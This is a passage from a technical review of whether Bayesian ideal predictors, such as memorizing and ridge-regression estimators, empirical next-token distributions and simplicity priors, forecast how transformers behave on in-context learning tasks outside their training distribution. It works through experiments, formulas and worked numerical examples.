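A version with one number instead of eight shows how much the two estimators can differ. Suppose the list contains two slopes, 1 and −1, and the network is given a new task with slope 0.5, whose first example happens to have zero noise, so $x=1$ and $y=0.5$. The squared misfit is 0.25 for slope 1 and 2.25 for slope −1, which gives weights of $e^{-0.5}=0.607$ and $e^{-4.5}=0.011$, or 98.2% and 1.8% of the total. The discrete estimator's slope is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964, while ridge regression's is 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4. At the input 2, where the true value is 1, the discrete estimator predicts 1.93 and ridge predicts 0.80.

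Three more examples like the first make the discrete estimator worse. Its slope is now 1.00 to two decimals, so it predicts 2.00, and further examples bring the slope even closer to 1. Ridge regression gives a slope of 2/4.25 = 0.47 and predicts 0.94. On a training task, the discrete estimator does better. If the true slope is 1 and the only example is $x=1$, $y=1$, the discrete estimator's slope is 0.999 and the ridge slope is 0.8. At the input 2, where the true value is 2, they predict 2.00 and 1.60.

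The training objective determines the answer for the new slope, even though no training task had that slope. Noise can take any value, so the example $x=1$, $y=0.5$ has positive density under the training mixture. The objective therefore has a unique optimum there, which is the discrete estimator's answer, 1.93.

### What the networks did as the list grew

The main network was an eight-layer transformer trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks on the list, its errors were close to the discrete estimator's, so it was nearly optimal on the training tasks and did badly on new ones. With longer lists, it began to do better than the discrete estimator on new tasks and worse on the training tasks. With 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the discrete estimator still failed.

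The errors changed gradually, so Raventós and colleagues used a different test to locate a threshold. They kept the list of tasks fixed and trained the network on two or four times as many sequences. For lists of up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, this extra practice brought the network closer to the discrete estimator, as one would expect. From $2^{15}$ tasks on, it made the network's predictions more like those of ridge regression, on training tasks as well as new ones. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

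The threshold depends on the network as well as the data. A smaller transformer with four layers crossed it between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Making that transformer deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the main network made no difference. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, but above the threshold, networks with more weight decay imitated ridge regression less accurately. Someone who knows the training data and the loss, but not the network's size or the amount of weight decay, therefore can't tell which ideal to use for a list of 5,000 tasks.

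The threshold grew slowly with the number of dimensions, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32. The number of tasks the discrete estimator needs to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension. With about a million tasks, the networks stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the discrete estimator moved further from it as the dimension increased.

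### An optimum for tasks the network never saw

The usual argument for a normative explanation is that training pushes a network towards the minimum of its loss. The discrete estimator attains that minimum here, however long the list of training tasks, so the network should approach it. Above the threshold, the network instead behaves like ridge regression, which minimizes the loss over a distribution that includes infinitely many tasks absent from training, and its training loss is higher than the discrete estimator's would be.

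Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had memorized the list imprecisely. They compared it with an estimator that replaces each task on the list with a small Gaussian cloud, using the width that worked best on new tasks. With $2^{13}$ or more tasks, the network still outperformed this estimator. They also tested whether the networks needed more training by training the small transformers four times as long, and the threshold stayed where it was.

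The remaining explanation is some inductive bias. The researchers suggest implicit regularization, a tendency of training to prefer simpler solutions without an explicit penalty, which is consistent with the effect of weight decay. Memorizing also becomes less useful as the list grows, because the discrete estimator's error on training tasks approaches that of ridge regression. At the same time, the network has to store more vectors to memorize the list. This makes the result less mysterious, but the argument is about networks, not the training objective.

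Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network follows the generating process or approximates ridge regression whatever the task distribution. They drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and for which ridge regression is not optimal. The threshold was again between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, and above it the networks' error on new tasks approached that of a network trained on an unlimited supply of Laplace tasks. This supports the generating process as the right reference, though not very strongly, because after enough examples almost any broad prior gives nearly the same estimate. The error on long prompts therefore contains little information about the prior.

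Later work disputes how permanent the switch is. Wurgaft and colleagues found that regression networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks approached both ideals during training, but approached the memorizing predictor faster. They conclude that memorization continues past the threshold and present this as a refutation. A network can approach both ideals at once, and measuring only its distance from ridge regression would miss this. However, 512 tasks is far below $2^{14}$, and with so few tasks the networks of Raventós and colleagues also moved towards the discrete estimator with more data. The experiments therefore do not test the original claim, which applies above $2^{14}$ tasks.

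Theory and experiments on other tasks give mixed evidence on whether the general solution lasts. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a case in which the general solution appears first and eventually gives way to the specialised one, over a period that lengthens with task diversity. Gibson and colleagues trained networks on Markov chains and, extrapolating from their measurements, expect that a network trained on more than about 7,000 chains would never memorize them. They also found that with more than about 256 chains, their network could memorize only some of them, so neither ideal describes its behaviour on all the training tasks.

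Part of the disagreement is only about the word "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the training task mixture. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the true distribution of tasks, and that we should ask under what assumptions a network is Bayesian. Both descriptions are correct once we specify which distribution each one uses.

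### Tasks beyond the generating process

In these experiments the new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so the generating process and the deployment distribution were identical. Goddard, Smith and colleagues separated the two in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025). Their tasks were ten-dimensional vectors of length one, which lie on a sphere. Each training sequence used a new vector from a cap of the sphere, which contained all vectors within a certain angle of a fixed pole. The test tasks came from the whole sphere.

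When the cap's angle was below about 120°, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. At larger angles they did about equally well everywhere. With noise of variance 0.25 in the targets, this change came at about 135°. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap can't match these larger-angle networks outside the cap, because its estimate is an average of vectors inside the cap, and no such average equals a vector on the uncovered part of the sphere. At the far pole, the networks therefore outperformed the ideal derived from the process that generated their tasks.

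The gap in training was smaller than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap of 120° covers about 94% of it and a cap of 135° covers more than 99%. Still, the far pole is 60° from the nearest training task for the first cap and 45° for the second, and the networks solved tasks there. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also proves that, for tasks in low-dimensional subspaces, diverse training can extend a learner's competence to regions with zero training density.

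Two candidates for an ideal that predicts this behaviour are a uniform prior over the whole sphere and ordinary least squares, which the networks' errors resembled. Nothing in the training program selects either one, and Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would reproduce their results. In the regressions with a fixed list, by contrast, the program that drew the list at least contained the normal distribution. Here an analyst who wants a normative forecast has to guess how far beyond its training tasks the network will generalize, and a guess that was right for the 120° cap would have been wrong for a 60° cap.

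### The literal minimizer for a language model

For a language model, nobody can write down the process that generated the text, and it isn't even clear what should count as a task. The finite training set is available, however, and Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, used it as the reference. A token is a word or a piece of one. The empirical next-token distribution is

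$$p(\text{token}\mid\text{context})=\frac{\text{number of times the token follows the context}}{\text{number of times the context occurs}}$$

with both counts taken over the training text. If a model could represent any function at all, this one would minimize its training loss. Izzo compared it with the predictions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have public training data. These are small models by current standards.

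Most contexts longer than about 20 tokens occur only once, and a random sample would consist almost entirely of them. Izzo therefore chose about 84,000 contexts of 1 to 64 tokens, spread over different lengths and frequencies. Izzo measured disagreement by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

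For 20% of the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match. The best matches were frequent boilerplate with only one likely continuation, such as templates and markup. Agreement generally improved with model size and training. The 20% depends on how the sample was built, so the share in ordinary text may differ.

Two kinds of context produced large mismatches, the first being rare contexts. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once in the training text, so the empirical distribution gives the one continuation that followed them a probability of one. The largest model spread its probability over many continuations and gave that one almost none. The model's behaviour is clearly better than the ideal's for predicting new text. The finite training set is a poor reference here because one occurrence is very little evidence of what could follow.

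The other kind of large mismatch, which is more surprising, occurs in some contexts that appear more than 10,000 times, typically because many different tokens can follow them. One fragment of code that declares a text variable occurs 14,151 times, and its continuations are about as varied as an even choice among 310 tokens. For this fragment, the largest model's distance from the empirical distribution was 0.79, far too large for a small sample to explain. Among frequent contexts, the rank correlation between the variety of continuations and the distance was 0.81 for this model.

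*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) offers an explanation. Its analysis of a language model's final layer shows that a distribution spread evenly over $k$ tokens takes about $k$ times as much capacity to store as a single certain token. The spread distribution also takes longer to learn and requires a larger internal vector. Izzo has evidence against vector size as the main cause in the Pythia models. Probabilities built from vectors of the same size, with no other constraints, fitted the sample much better than the models did. But that test used 84,000 contexts, and a model has to handle billions with one set of weights. Limited capacity and slow learning remain plausible causes, and the empirical ideal leaves out both constraints.

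Even "the loss the model was trained on" can be read in two ways. Training cuts the text into blocks of 2,048 tokens, and the model makes predictions only for contexts that start at the beginning of a block, so strictly the minimizer should count only those occurrences. Izzo also computed this version, and the models matched it less well than the version that counts occurrences anywhere, partly because it has about 2,000 times fewer occurrences to count. But shifting the starting points by one token, or by half a block, hardly changed the match, so the models had learned to treat a passage in much the same way wherever it began. The reference that fits better is again wider than the one the loss specifies, as it was for the small transformer that behaved more like ridge regression, though the effect here is modest.

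For a context that never occurs in the training data, both counts are zero and the empirical ideal is undefined. Nearly every long prompt that a user might write is such a context. A common remedy, called backoff, drops words from the start of the context until the remainder does occur in the data. Izzo decided against it because the resulting distribution doesn't minimize the training loss on the full context. Without backoff, the reference involves no arbitrary choices, but it covers only contexts that occur in the training data.

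### Can a reference chosen afterwards fit anything?

If a network can follow the training mixture, the generating process or something wider than both, an analyst can observe its behaviour first and then choose whichever reference distribution fits. *The Bayesian boom*, a review of the dispute over this freedom in psychology, summarises Bowers and Davis's 2012 argument that free choice of priors, likelihoods and utilities often makes Bayesian models unfalsifiable, producing "just so" stories in which almost any behaviour counts as optimal. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* makes the same criticism of recent neuroscience, but grants that the models can be useful summaries of behaviour.

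The objection is provably right if any distribution can serve as the reference. Any network that predicts the next token defines a distribution over whole sequences, because we can multiply its predictions together. If we take that distribution as the reference, the network is exactly optimal, however absurd its predictions are. Every network is therefore ideal for some distribution, so knowing this about a particular network doesn't help us predict its behaviour.

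Restrictions change this quickly. If the reference has to be a prior over coin biases, any single answer fits some prior, but the same prior has to fit every answer the network gives. If $\theta$ is the bias, the probability of a one is $\mathbb{E}[\theta]$ before the first toss and $\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]/\mathbb{E}[\theta]$ after a one. The second probability is never smaller than the first because a variance can't be negative. No prior over coin biases fits a network that lowers its probability of a one after seeing a one, or a network that gives different predictions after one, one, zero and after zero, one, one.

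*How to grow a self* quotes a similar reply from defenders of Bayesian psychology: a specific model is falsifiable, but a framework for building models usually isn't. This is fair, but it means that a successful prediction also supports only the specific model. Evidence that ridge regression predicts one set of transformers doesn't support a different ideal that someone later fits to a language model.

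Even a restricted reference may not be identifiable from behaviour. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* constructs a two-dimensional regression with a single example and two different priors. After the example, both priors give the same average estimate, so their best predictions under squared error are the same for every new input. But at one input, the first prior puts most of its probability around a single value, while the second puts most of it around two separate values. Comparing average predictions can't distinguish these references or show an analyst who picks one where they would diverge.

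The simplest protection is to take the reference from the program that produces the data, as Feder and Urbanke did. The two ideals of Raventós and colleagues also have no adjustable parts, since the list, the normal distribution and the noise variance determine every prediction. Raventós and colleagues left open which of the two applies, but a choice between two complete sets of predictions gives an analyst very little room to fit thousands of numbers, and both can fail. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* reports such a case. On an unfamiliar regression prompt, the posterior it extracted from a network trained on eight tasks matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing posterior, although the extraction method may be at fault.

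That choice matters a great deal out of distribution, though, because the two ideals differ most on new tasks. An analyst could make it using only familiar inputs, by checking which ideal the network resembles on training tasks, and then forecast the network's predictions on new ones. The results of Raventós and colleagues suggest that this would have worked for very short and very long lists, where the network followed the same ideal on training and new tasks. But they measured both together, so it wasn't a forecast. The procedure would also get harder as the list grows, because the ideals' answers on training tasks become more similar.

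Wurgaft and colleagues selected their reference on held-out conditions instead. They fitted three parameters that determine how a blend of the two ideals changes with training time and task diversity. Across fitted and unseen conditions together, the blend accounted for about 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. This is a real constraint, since three numbers can't encode how networks behave in many untested conditions. But all the sequences came from training tasks, and in three classification settings the blend failed until the researchers multiplied their measure of the generalizing predictor's complexity by five. Although they report this openly, it is the kind of repair the critics have in mind, and those three settings can't count as successful forecasts.

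Izzo's empirical distribution has no parameters to adjust, so its failures on rare and ambiguous contexts are informative. Extending it to unseen text requires a rule such as backoff, which has many versions. An analyst could choose one version using some of the contexts, then record its predictions for the others before running the model on them. The training loss still wouldn't single out that version, but the predictions could prove wrong.

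## Can theory say in advance which solution a network will learn?

The memorizing and generalizing predictors each give a complete set of predictions, but neither comes with a rule for when a network will follow it. Such a rule would let an analyst choose between them from the training conditions, before looking at the network's behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues propose one by treating training itself as Bayesian inference, with whole predictors as the hypotheses and the training data as the evidence.

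### Posterior odds between two predictors

Let $N$ be the number of training steps and $D$ the number of training tasks, or task diversity. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the memorizing predictor $M$ against the generalizing predictor $G$ depend on how much better $M$ predicts the training data and on how plausible each predictor was before seeing that data.

The evidence from the data for $M$ over $G$ grows with training, because $M$'s average loss on training sequences is lower by $\Delta L(D)$. For an ideal learner, each sequence would add this difference to the log odds of $M$ over $G$, for a total of $N\,\Delta L(D)$ after $N$ sequences. Networks gain less than this from each step, and the gain shrinks as training goes on. The gap between their loss and its final value typically shrinks in proportion to $1/N^{\alpha}$, which, summed over training, grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$. Wurgaft and colleagues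 therefore replace $N$ with an effective number of samples, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

The initial plausibility expresses a preference for simple predictors. A predictor's Kolmogorov complexity $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and a standard prior halves the probability for every extra bit. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly. To estimate it, the researchers wrote each predictor as code, added any data the code needs, compressed the result with four off-the-shelf programs and took the smallest file. $M$ needs the whole list of tasks, so its complexity rises with $D$, while that of $G$ does not. A program that is short for a computer may still be costly for a transformer, so they also raise $K$ to a power $\beta$. The log odds are then

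$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

and the forecast for the network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors:

$$w\,M+(1-w)\,G,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

The network's weights don't appear anywhere in the calculation.

To illustrate how the odds shift with training length, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\gamma\,\Delta L$ is 0.02 and the complexity term is 4, so that $\eta=0.02\sqrt{N}-4$. For the two answers, take the predictions from the coin example after 40 ones in 100 tosses, which are 0.200 for the memorizing predictor and 0.402 for the generalizing predictor.

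| Training steps | Log odds for memorizing | Weight on memorizing | Forecast probability of a one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −3 | 4.7% | 0.392 |
| 10,000 | −2 | 11.9% | 0.378 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 50% | 0.301 |
| 90,000 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.224 |
| 160,000 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.204 |

Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the forecast is close to the generalizing answer. Later, the accumulated evidence outweighs the penalty. The data and the objective stay the same throughout, so anyone forecasting this network's answer has to know how long it trained.

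The weight in this formula depends only on training. A learner that applied Bayes' rule throughout would also adjust the weight based on the prompt, and on unfamiliar prompts the adjustment can be huge. A particular sequence with 40 ones in 100 tosses is about 8,500 times as probable under the prior that covers all biases as under the prior with only 0.2 and 0.8. After 90,000 steps, this would turn odds of 7 to 1 for memorizing into odds of more than 1,000 to 1 for generalizing, and the forecast would be 0.402 instead of 0.224. On a typical prompt from one of the training coins, $M$ and $G$ give nearly the same answer, so the two versions would hardly differ, and we can't use success on such prompts to decide which version to use on unfamiliar ones.

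### Accuracy on conditions left out of the fit

Wurgaft and colleagues tried the formula in three settings. The first is the coin problem with more possible outcomes. Each task is an urn that holds 8, 12 or 16 types of ball in its own proportions, and the network predicts the next ball. The second is the regression problem with a fixed list of tasks. The third is classification. The network is given noisy versions of several items with their labels, then another noisy version of one of those items, and predicts its label. The memorizing predictor matches this last item against a list of training items and ignores the rest of the prompt. The generalizing predictor compares it with the other items in the prompt and gives most weight to the labels of the closest ones.

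For each combination of network width, prompt length and number of dimensions, the researchers trained 11 networks with different task diversities and recorded their predictions at many points in training. This produced 72 grids of training length and task diversity, which they call maps. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' outputs on 80% of a map and kept the other 20% for checking.

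The blend explained 97% of the variance in regression, and it also fit closely in the other two settings. Averaged over the maps, it agreed with the classification networks at a rate of 0.92, and its rank correlation with the urn networks' outputs was 0.97. These averages slightly overstate how well the formula works, because $M$ and $G$ give similar answers on training tasks when the list is long, and any mixture of the two then fits well. A stricter test compares the forecast weight $w$ with a measure of whether the network's outputs were closer to $M$ or to $G$. The correlation was 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings, although the researchers hadn't fitted the formula to this measure.

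The held-out conditions come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so predicting them may only require interpolating between neighbouring conditions. That is still useful, because an earlier method could not predict any condition it had not been fitted to. It fitted a separate weight for every condition, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of these maps. However, the three numbers fitted to one map don't carry over to a network of a different width.

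### When generalization gives way to memorization

A network whose weight moves from $G$ to $M$ first handles new tasks well and later loses the ability, even though its loss on training tasks keeps falling. This is transient generalization, which researchers had observed in transformers before anybody proposed this formula. Setting the log odds to zero gives the training length at which the change should happen:

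$$N^*(D)=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

With more tasks, the numerator grows because the list takes longer to write down, and the denominator shrinks because memorizing a long list improves the loss by less. The exponent magnifies both effects because it is greater than one. If doubling the number of tasks doubled the complexity term and cut the loss advantage by a fifth, the change in the example above would come at 250,000 steps instead of 40,000, more than six times as late. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore forecast that the time to memorization grows faster than linearly with task diversity. If the loss advantage gets close enough to zero, the time can become so long that the network never memorizes in practice.

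They tested this on urns, with up to 2 million training steps for 256 tasks and 10 million for 512. The measured times did grow faster than linearly, and most were close to the predicted values. At the two highest task diversities where they observed the change, the networks moved towards memorization more slowly than predicted.

The researchers describe a weakness in this test. When they trained at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), many networks stopped partway between the two predictors before reaching $M$. Gradually lowering the rate brought the networks closer to the formula, so they used that schedule for this experiment. In regression, however, the improvement appeared when the rate was built up over the first 500 steps of training, but not when it was built up over the first 5,000. The specific forecast of faster-than-linear growth was correct,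 but only for a training procedure chosen partly because it suits the theory.

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) explain the same sequence of events without using posterior odds or fitting anything to training runs. They studied regression with kernel machines, which predict from fixed measures of similarity between inputs and so cannot form circuits. They split the memorizing predictor into polynomial terms of the numbers in the prompt, and showed that these machines learn the terms in order of degree. The first-degree term applies the average training task to every prompt. The important third-degree term multiplies each example's input by its target, adds up the products and applies the result to the new input, which is roughly what ridge regression does. Higher-degree terms, which the machines learn last, pull the answer towards the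 nearest training task.

On this account, the generalizing solution is an unfinished version of the memorizing one. Up to the third degree, only the mean and variance of the training tasks matter. The list with slopes 1 and −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as the normal distribution. A learner that had picked up only these two statistics would have no basis for favouring a slope of 1 over a slope of 0.5. Turnbull and Simon built a similar list of four tasks in three dimensions, with mean zero and equal variance in every direction. A network with fixed random features learned from those four to solve new tasks almost perfectly, and it had not started to memorize after a billion samples.

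They then checked whether the idea also holds for ordinary transformers, which do learn features. Each transformer trained on a list of 256 regression tasks. The lists all had the same mean and spread and differed mainly in their fourth cumulant, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are relative to those of a normal distribution. All the transformers first approached the generalizing solution. Those trained on ordinary random lists began to memorize soonest, and those whose lists had 0.3 times the usual fourth cumulant began later. With a fourth cumulant of zero, the transformer kept generalizing until training ended.

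This result is hard to explain with a theory based on the length of the list. All the lists have 256 tasks, and the differences between their memorizing predictors were too small to explain the timing. The lists with altered tails were also symmetric about zero, so half of each list determines the other half, which should, if anything, make them easier to memorize. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would need a different measure of complexity to predict the order that Turnbull and Simon found. But the kernel theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and for transformers it predicts which list a network will memorize first but not how many steps that will take.

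### Does training favour simple functions?

The complexity penalty relies on the broader claim that neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that their inductive bias favours simple functions. One proposed explanation is that this bias exists largely before training. A network with random weights computes simple functions far more often than complicated ones, because a great many weight settings compute the same simple function. Gradient descent, the usual training method, may find simple functions for much the same reason.

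Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two processes directly. They trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones a million times, each time from new random weights. They also took a million samples of the functions that would result from drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit all 10,000 training images. They identified each function by its labels for 100 test images, which allows about $1.3\times10^{30}$ functions. The two processes mostly produced the same few functions. The 913 that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the gradient-descent runs and 99.96% of the random draws. On average, the trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images and the random draws 1.61%.

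Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the architecture, but they estimated the random draws with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that such results don't directly apply to practical networks, and they describe two later tests with conflicting results. In one, which used at most 32 training examples, randomly drawn networks that fit the examples generalized worse than trained networks. In the other, which used much more data, typical networks that fit the data well often generalized at least as well as trained ones.

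To reconcile these results, Pakman and colleagues studied datasets of intermediate size, using small networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. With 30 handwritten digits to learn from, a typical random network that fitted them all reached 28.5% test accuracy, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 digits, the accuracies were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap narrowed with more data in most of their comparisons, though a deeper network's gap widened again between 300 and 600 digits. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, for a simpler kind of model, random sampling generalizes better as depth increases, but not as width increases.

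So architecture accounts for a good part of the bias, and the training method accounts for more of it when data are scarce. This evidence is only indirect for out-of-distribution forecasts, because the test images came from the same datasets as the training images. Two functions that agree on 100 ordinary digits can still classify a blurred one differently.

### A bound that lets the inputs change

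Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a guarantee that doesn't require test inputs to resemble training inputs. The idea comes from Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that averages over all programs and in effect gives short ones more weight. Bushnaq replaces the programs with a network's possible weight settings. The learner starts with a uniform prior over these settings, updates by Bayes' rule after every labelled example, and predicts with the average of all settings, weighted by their posterior. Let $w^*$ be any one setting. Over any sequence of $N$ examples with yes-or-no labels, the learner's expected total loss satisfies

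$$\text{loss of learner}\;\le\;\text{loss of }w^*+N\epsilon+C(w^*,\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that we can choose. $C$ is the cost in bits of specifying $w^*$ to that tolerance. It equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of weight settings that agree with $w^*$, to within $\epsilon$ in log probability, on every possible input.

To prove this, suppose the settings that agree exactly with $w^*$ together hold 1/1,024 of the prior. The learner then gives the full sequence of labels at least 1/1,024 of the probability that $w^*$ gives it, so its total loss is at most ten bits higher than that of $w^*$. The bound holds wherever the inputs come from. An image classifier could see animals outdoors for the first half of the sequence and indoors for the second half, and its extra loss over the whole sequence would still be at most ten bits.

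The guarantee has two substantial conditions, though. First, a single weight setting $w^*$ must predict well both before and after the shift, because its errors count on the right-hand side of the bound. If the architecture can't represent a rule that works indoors, the bound allows the learner to fail there too. Second, the learner must be exactly Bayesian, which gradient descent is not. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies the related question of how far the guarantees of ideal Bayesian predictors hold when a learned network only approximates them.

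The learner in the proof also keeps updating throughout the sequence, even after the shift, whereas a network in use normally has fixed weights. If we freeze the learner after training, the bound on its loss for each new input includes all of $C$ again, and the learner can indefinitely repeat a mistake that further labels would have corrected.

Even for a learner that keeps updating, the bound can be extremely loose. If a network has 116,736 weights, like the coin network, and specifying a good setting takes one bit per weight, the total is 116,736 bits. Spread over 1.28 million training examples, that is a negligible 0.09 bits each. But the bound doesn't restrict when the learner incurs the loss, so all of it could fall on the first thousand examples after the shift, at about 117 bits each, compared with one bit for a fifty-fifty guess. A tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.01 adds another 10,000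 bits over a million examples.

Nobody knows how large $C$ is for real networks, and Bushnaq lists this as an open problem. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates a related quantity for a language model with 31 million weights: the chance that random initial weights would give a model within a small KL divergence of the trained one. Agreement on every possible input is a stricter requirement, so fewer weight settings would meet it and $C$ would probably be higher. Excluding inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness in Bushnaq's example, tightens the bound. This requires some knowledge of the deployment distribution, but much less than a full description.

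The bound therefore gives a reason to expect simple solutions to carry over to new inputs. It doesn't identify which solution a particular network has learned, and it limits how large the errors can be but doesn't predict the outputs.

### How much has to come from the learner?

A forecast of this kind is limited to the candidates that the analyst supplies. The formula divides all the weight between $M$ and $G$ even if the network is following some third rule. A regression network may do so at the start of training, when it can give the same constant answer to every prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues exclude this early period with a cutoff chosen by judgement. The Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues have four candidates, since a predictor can either memorize or generalize, and can use either the frequencies of single states or the transitions between them. As the number of chains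 grows, the candidate with the lowest loss on training sequences switches from one that memorizes state frequencies to one that generalizes from transitions. An analyst who had listed only the two frequency-based predictors would have missed this switch.

Wurgaft and colleagues expect that their model would be easy to extend to four candidates. That seems right for synthetic data, because the program that generates the data suggests which candidates to list. Turnbull and Simon partly avoid having to list candidates by deriving the intermediate solutions from the memorizing predictor itself, which they can do because they know which functions their kernel machines learn first.

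Simplicity also depends on the learner. Consider a network that has to copy a binary number from its inputs to its outputs and is trained only on odd numbers. "Copy every digit" is a very short program. But the last digit of an odd number is always 1, so nothing in training pushes an ordinary fully connected network to link the last output to the last input, and it will usually get even numbers wrong. An architecture that treats every digit the same way would not have this problem. Bushnaq raises the same issue more generally and suspects that a uniform prior over weights resembles a prior over short programs only for some architectures, if any. Which rule is simplest for a network can even vary with its depth and the amount of weight decay.

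The urn, regression and classification experiments show this dependence as well. The fitted value of $\beta$ falls exponentially as the network's feed-forward layers get wider, so complexity counts less against a solution in wider networks, and they memorize more. In the three classification settings where the researchers had to multiply one predictor's complexity by five, the code for the two predictors compressed to about the same size, yet networks with few training tasks showed a clear bias toward memorizing. Comparing a new item with those in the prompt must be harder for a transformer than the length of the code suggests. Wurgaft and colleagues call the simple relation they assume between the two kinds of complexity a crucial limitation.

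The most serious objection is that the formula uses fitted constants, while an account that derives behaviour from the task shouldn't need to observe the network first. When the researchers removed $\beta$, the formula penalized complexity much more sharply than the transformers did. When they removed $\alpha$, it predicted memorization far too early. The formula therefore makes wrong predictions when it relies only on the task, the data and a universal preference for short programs.

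In defence of the approach, rational analysis has always allowed a few assumptions about a learner's computational limits. The two exponents and the scale factor are few enough, and they have a plausible meaning, since they describe how fast the network learns and how strongly complexity counts against a solution. The two predictors still come entirely from the data-generating program. The result can fairly be called a normative account of the possible solutions combined with an empirical account of the learner's preference between them. The trend in $\beta$ is regular enough to test directly whether that preference can be known in advance, by fitting the trend on narrow networks, extrapolating to a much wider one, and writing down the predictions before training it.

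## How accurately has the Bayesian ideal forecast behaviour on unfamiliar prompts?

Once an analyst has chosen a reference distribution, the Bayesian ideal defines a prediction for every prompt, including those where the prediction is wrong. Müller and colleagues calculated a coin example. The coin is fair, but the predictor's prior allows only the biases 0.3 and 0.6, each with probability one half. One head and one tail have probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under the larger bias and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the smaller. Each such pair therefore multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 8/7, which adds about 0.067 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per toss to the log odds.

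| Balanced tosses | Odds for 0.6 over 0.3 | Predicted probability of heads | Regret in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.450 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.498 | below 0.001 |
| 40 | 14 to 1 | 0.581 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 794 to 1 | 0.600 | 0.029 |

After ten tosses the prediction is almost right, because the odds are close to two to one and those odds happen to average the two wrong biases to 0.5. More data then makes the prediction worse. By 100 tosses the odds are roughly 800 to 1, and the predictor is nearly certain of a wrong bias. These figures assume equal numbers of heads and tails, which real tosses seldom produce. In about 14% of fair-coin sequences, the ideal still favours 0.3 after 100 tosses. That share shrinks in longer sequences because the posterior concentrates on whichever bias has the smaller KL divergence from the truth.

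If a trained network behaves like this ideal, its predictions should get worse as it sees more evidence. Müller and colleagues calculated this effect without a network, but Feder and Urbanke's results for their two-coin network on the 0.4 coin can be used to test it. After 256 tosses, the network's regret was 0.130 bits and the ideal's was 0.151. The difference would be explained if the network always answered 0.212 instead of 0.200.

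### Four tests on sequences with shared structure

Feder and Urbanke's main experiments used Markov chains, which have more unknown probabilities than a coin. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one, so a chain with 64 tokens has 64 rows of probabilities, one for each current token. To draw a row, the program multiplies random probability vectors entry by entry and rescales the result to sum to one. The number of vectors is the row's depth. At depth 0 all tokens are equally likely, and at greater depths a few tokens have most of the probability.

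In the "product" family, each token stands for a pair of values between 1 and 8, and the two values follow independent chains. A fixed table assigns a label to each pair. A learner that has picked up this structure needs to estimate two 8-by-8 tables instead of one 64-by-64 table. In the "shared-base" family, the program draws a new base distribution for every sequence, in which a few tokens are common and most are rare. Every row is a reshaped version of that base, so what follows one token helps predict what follows the others.

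The ideal predictor knows the family and the prior, but not the values drawn for the current sequence. If $P_\theta(x)$ is the probability of the sequence $x$ under parameters $\theta$, the ideal gives token $b$ the probability

$$Q(b\mid x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[P_\theta(xb)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[P_\theta(x)\right]}$$

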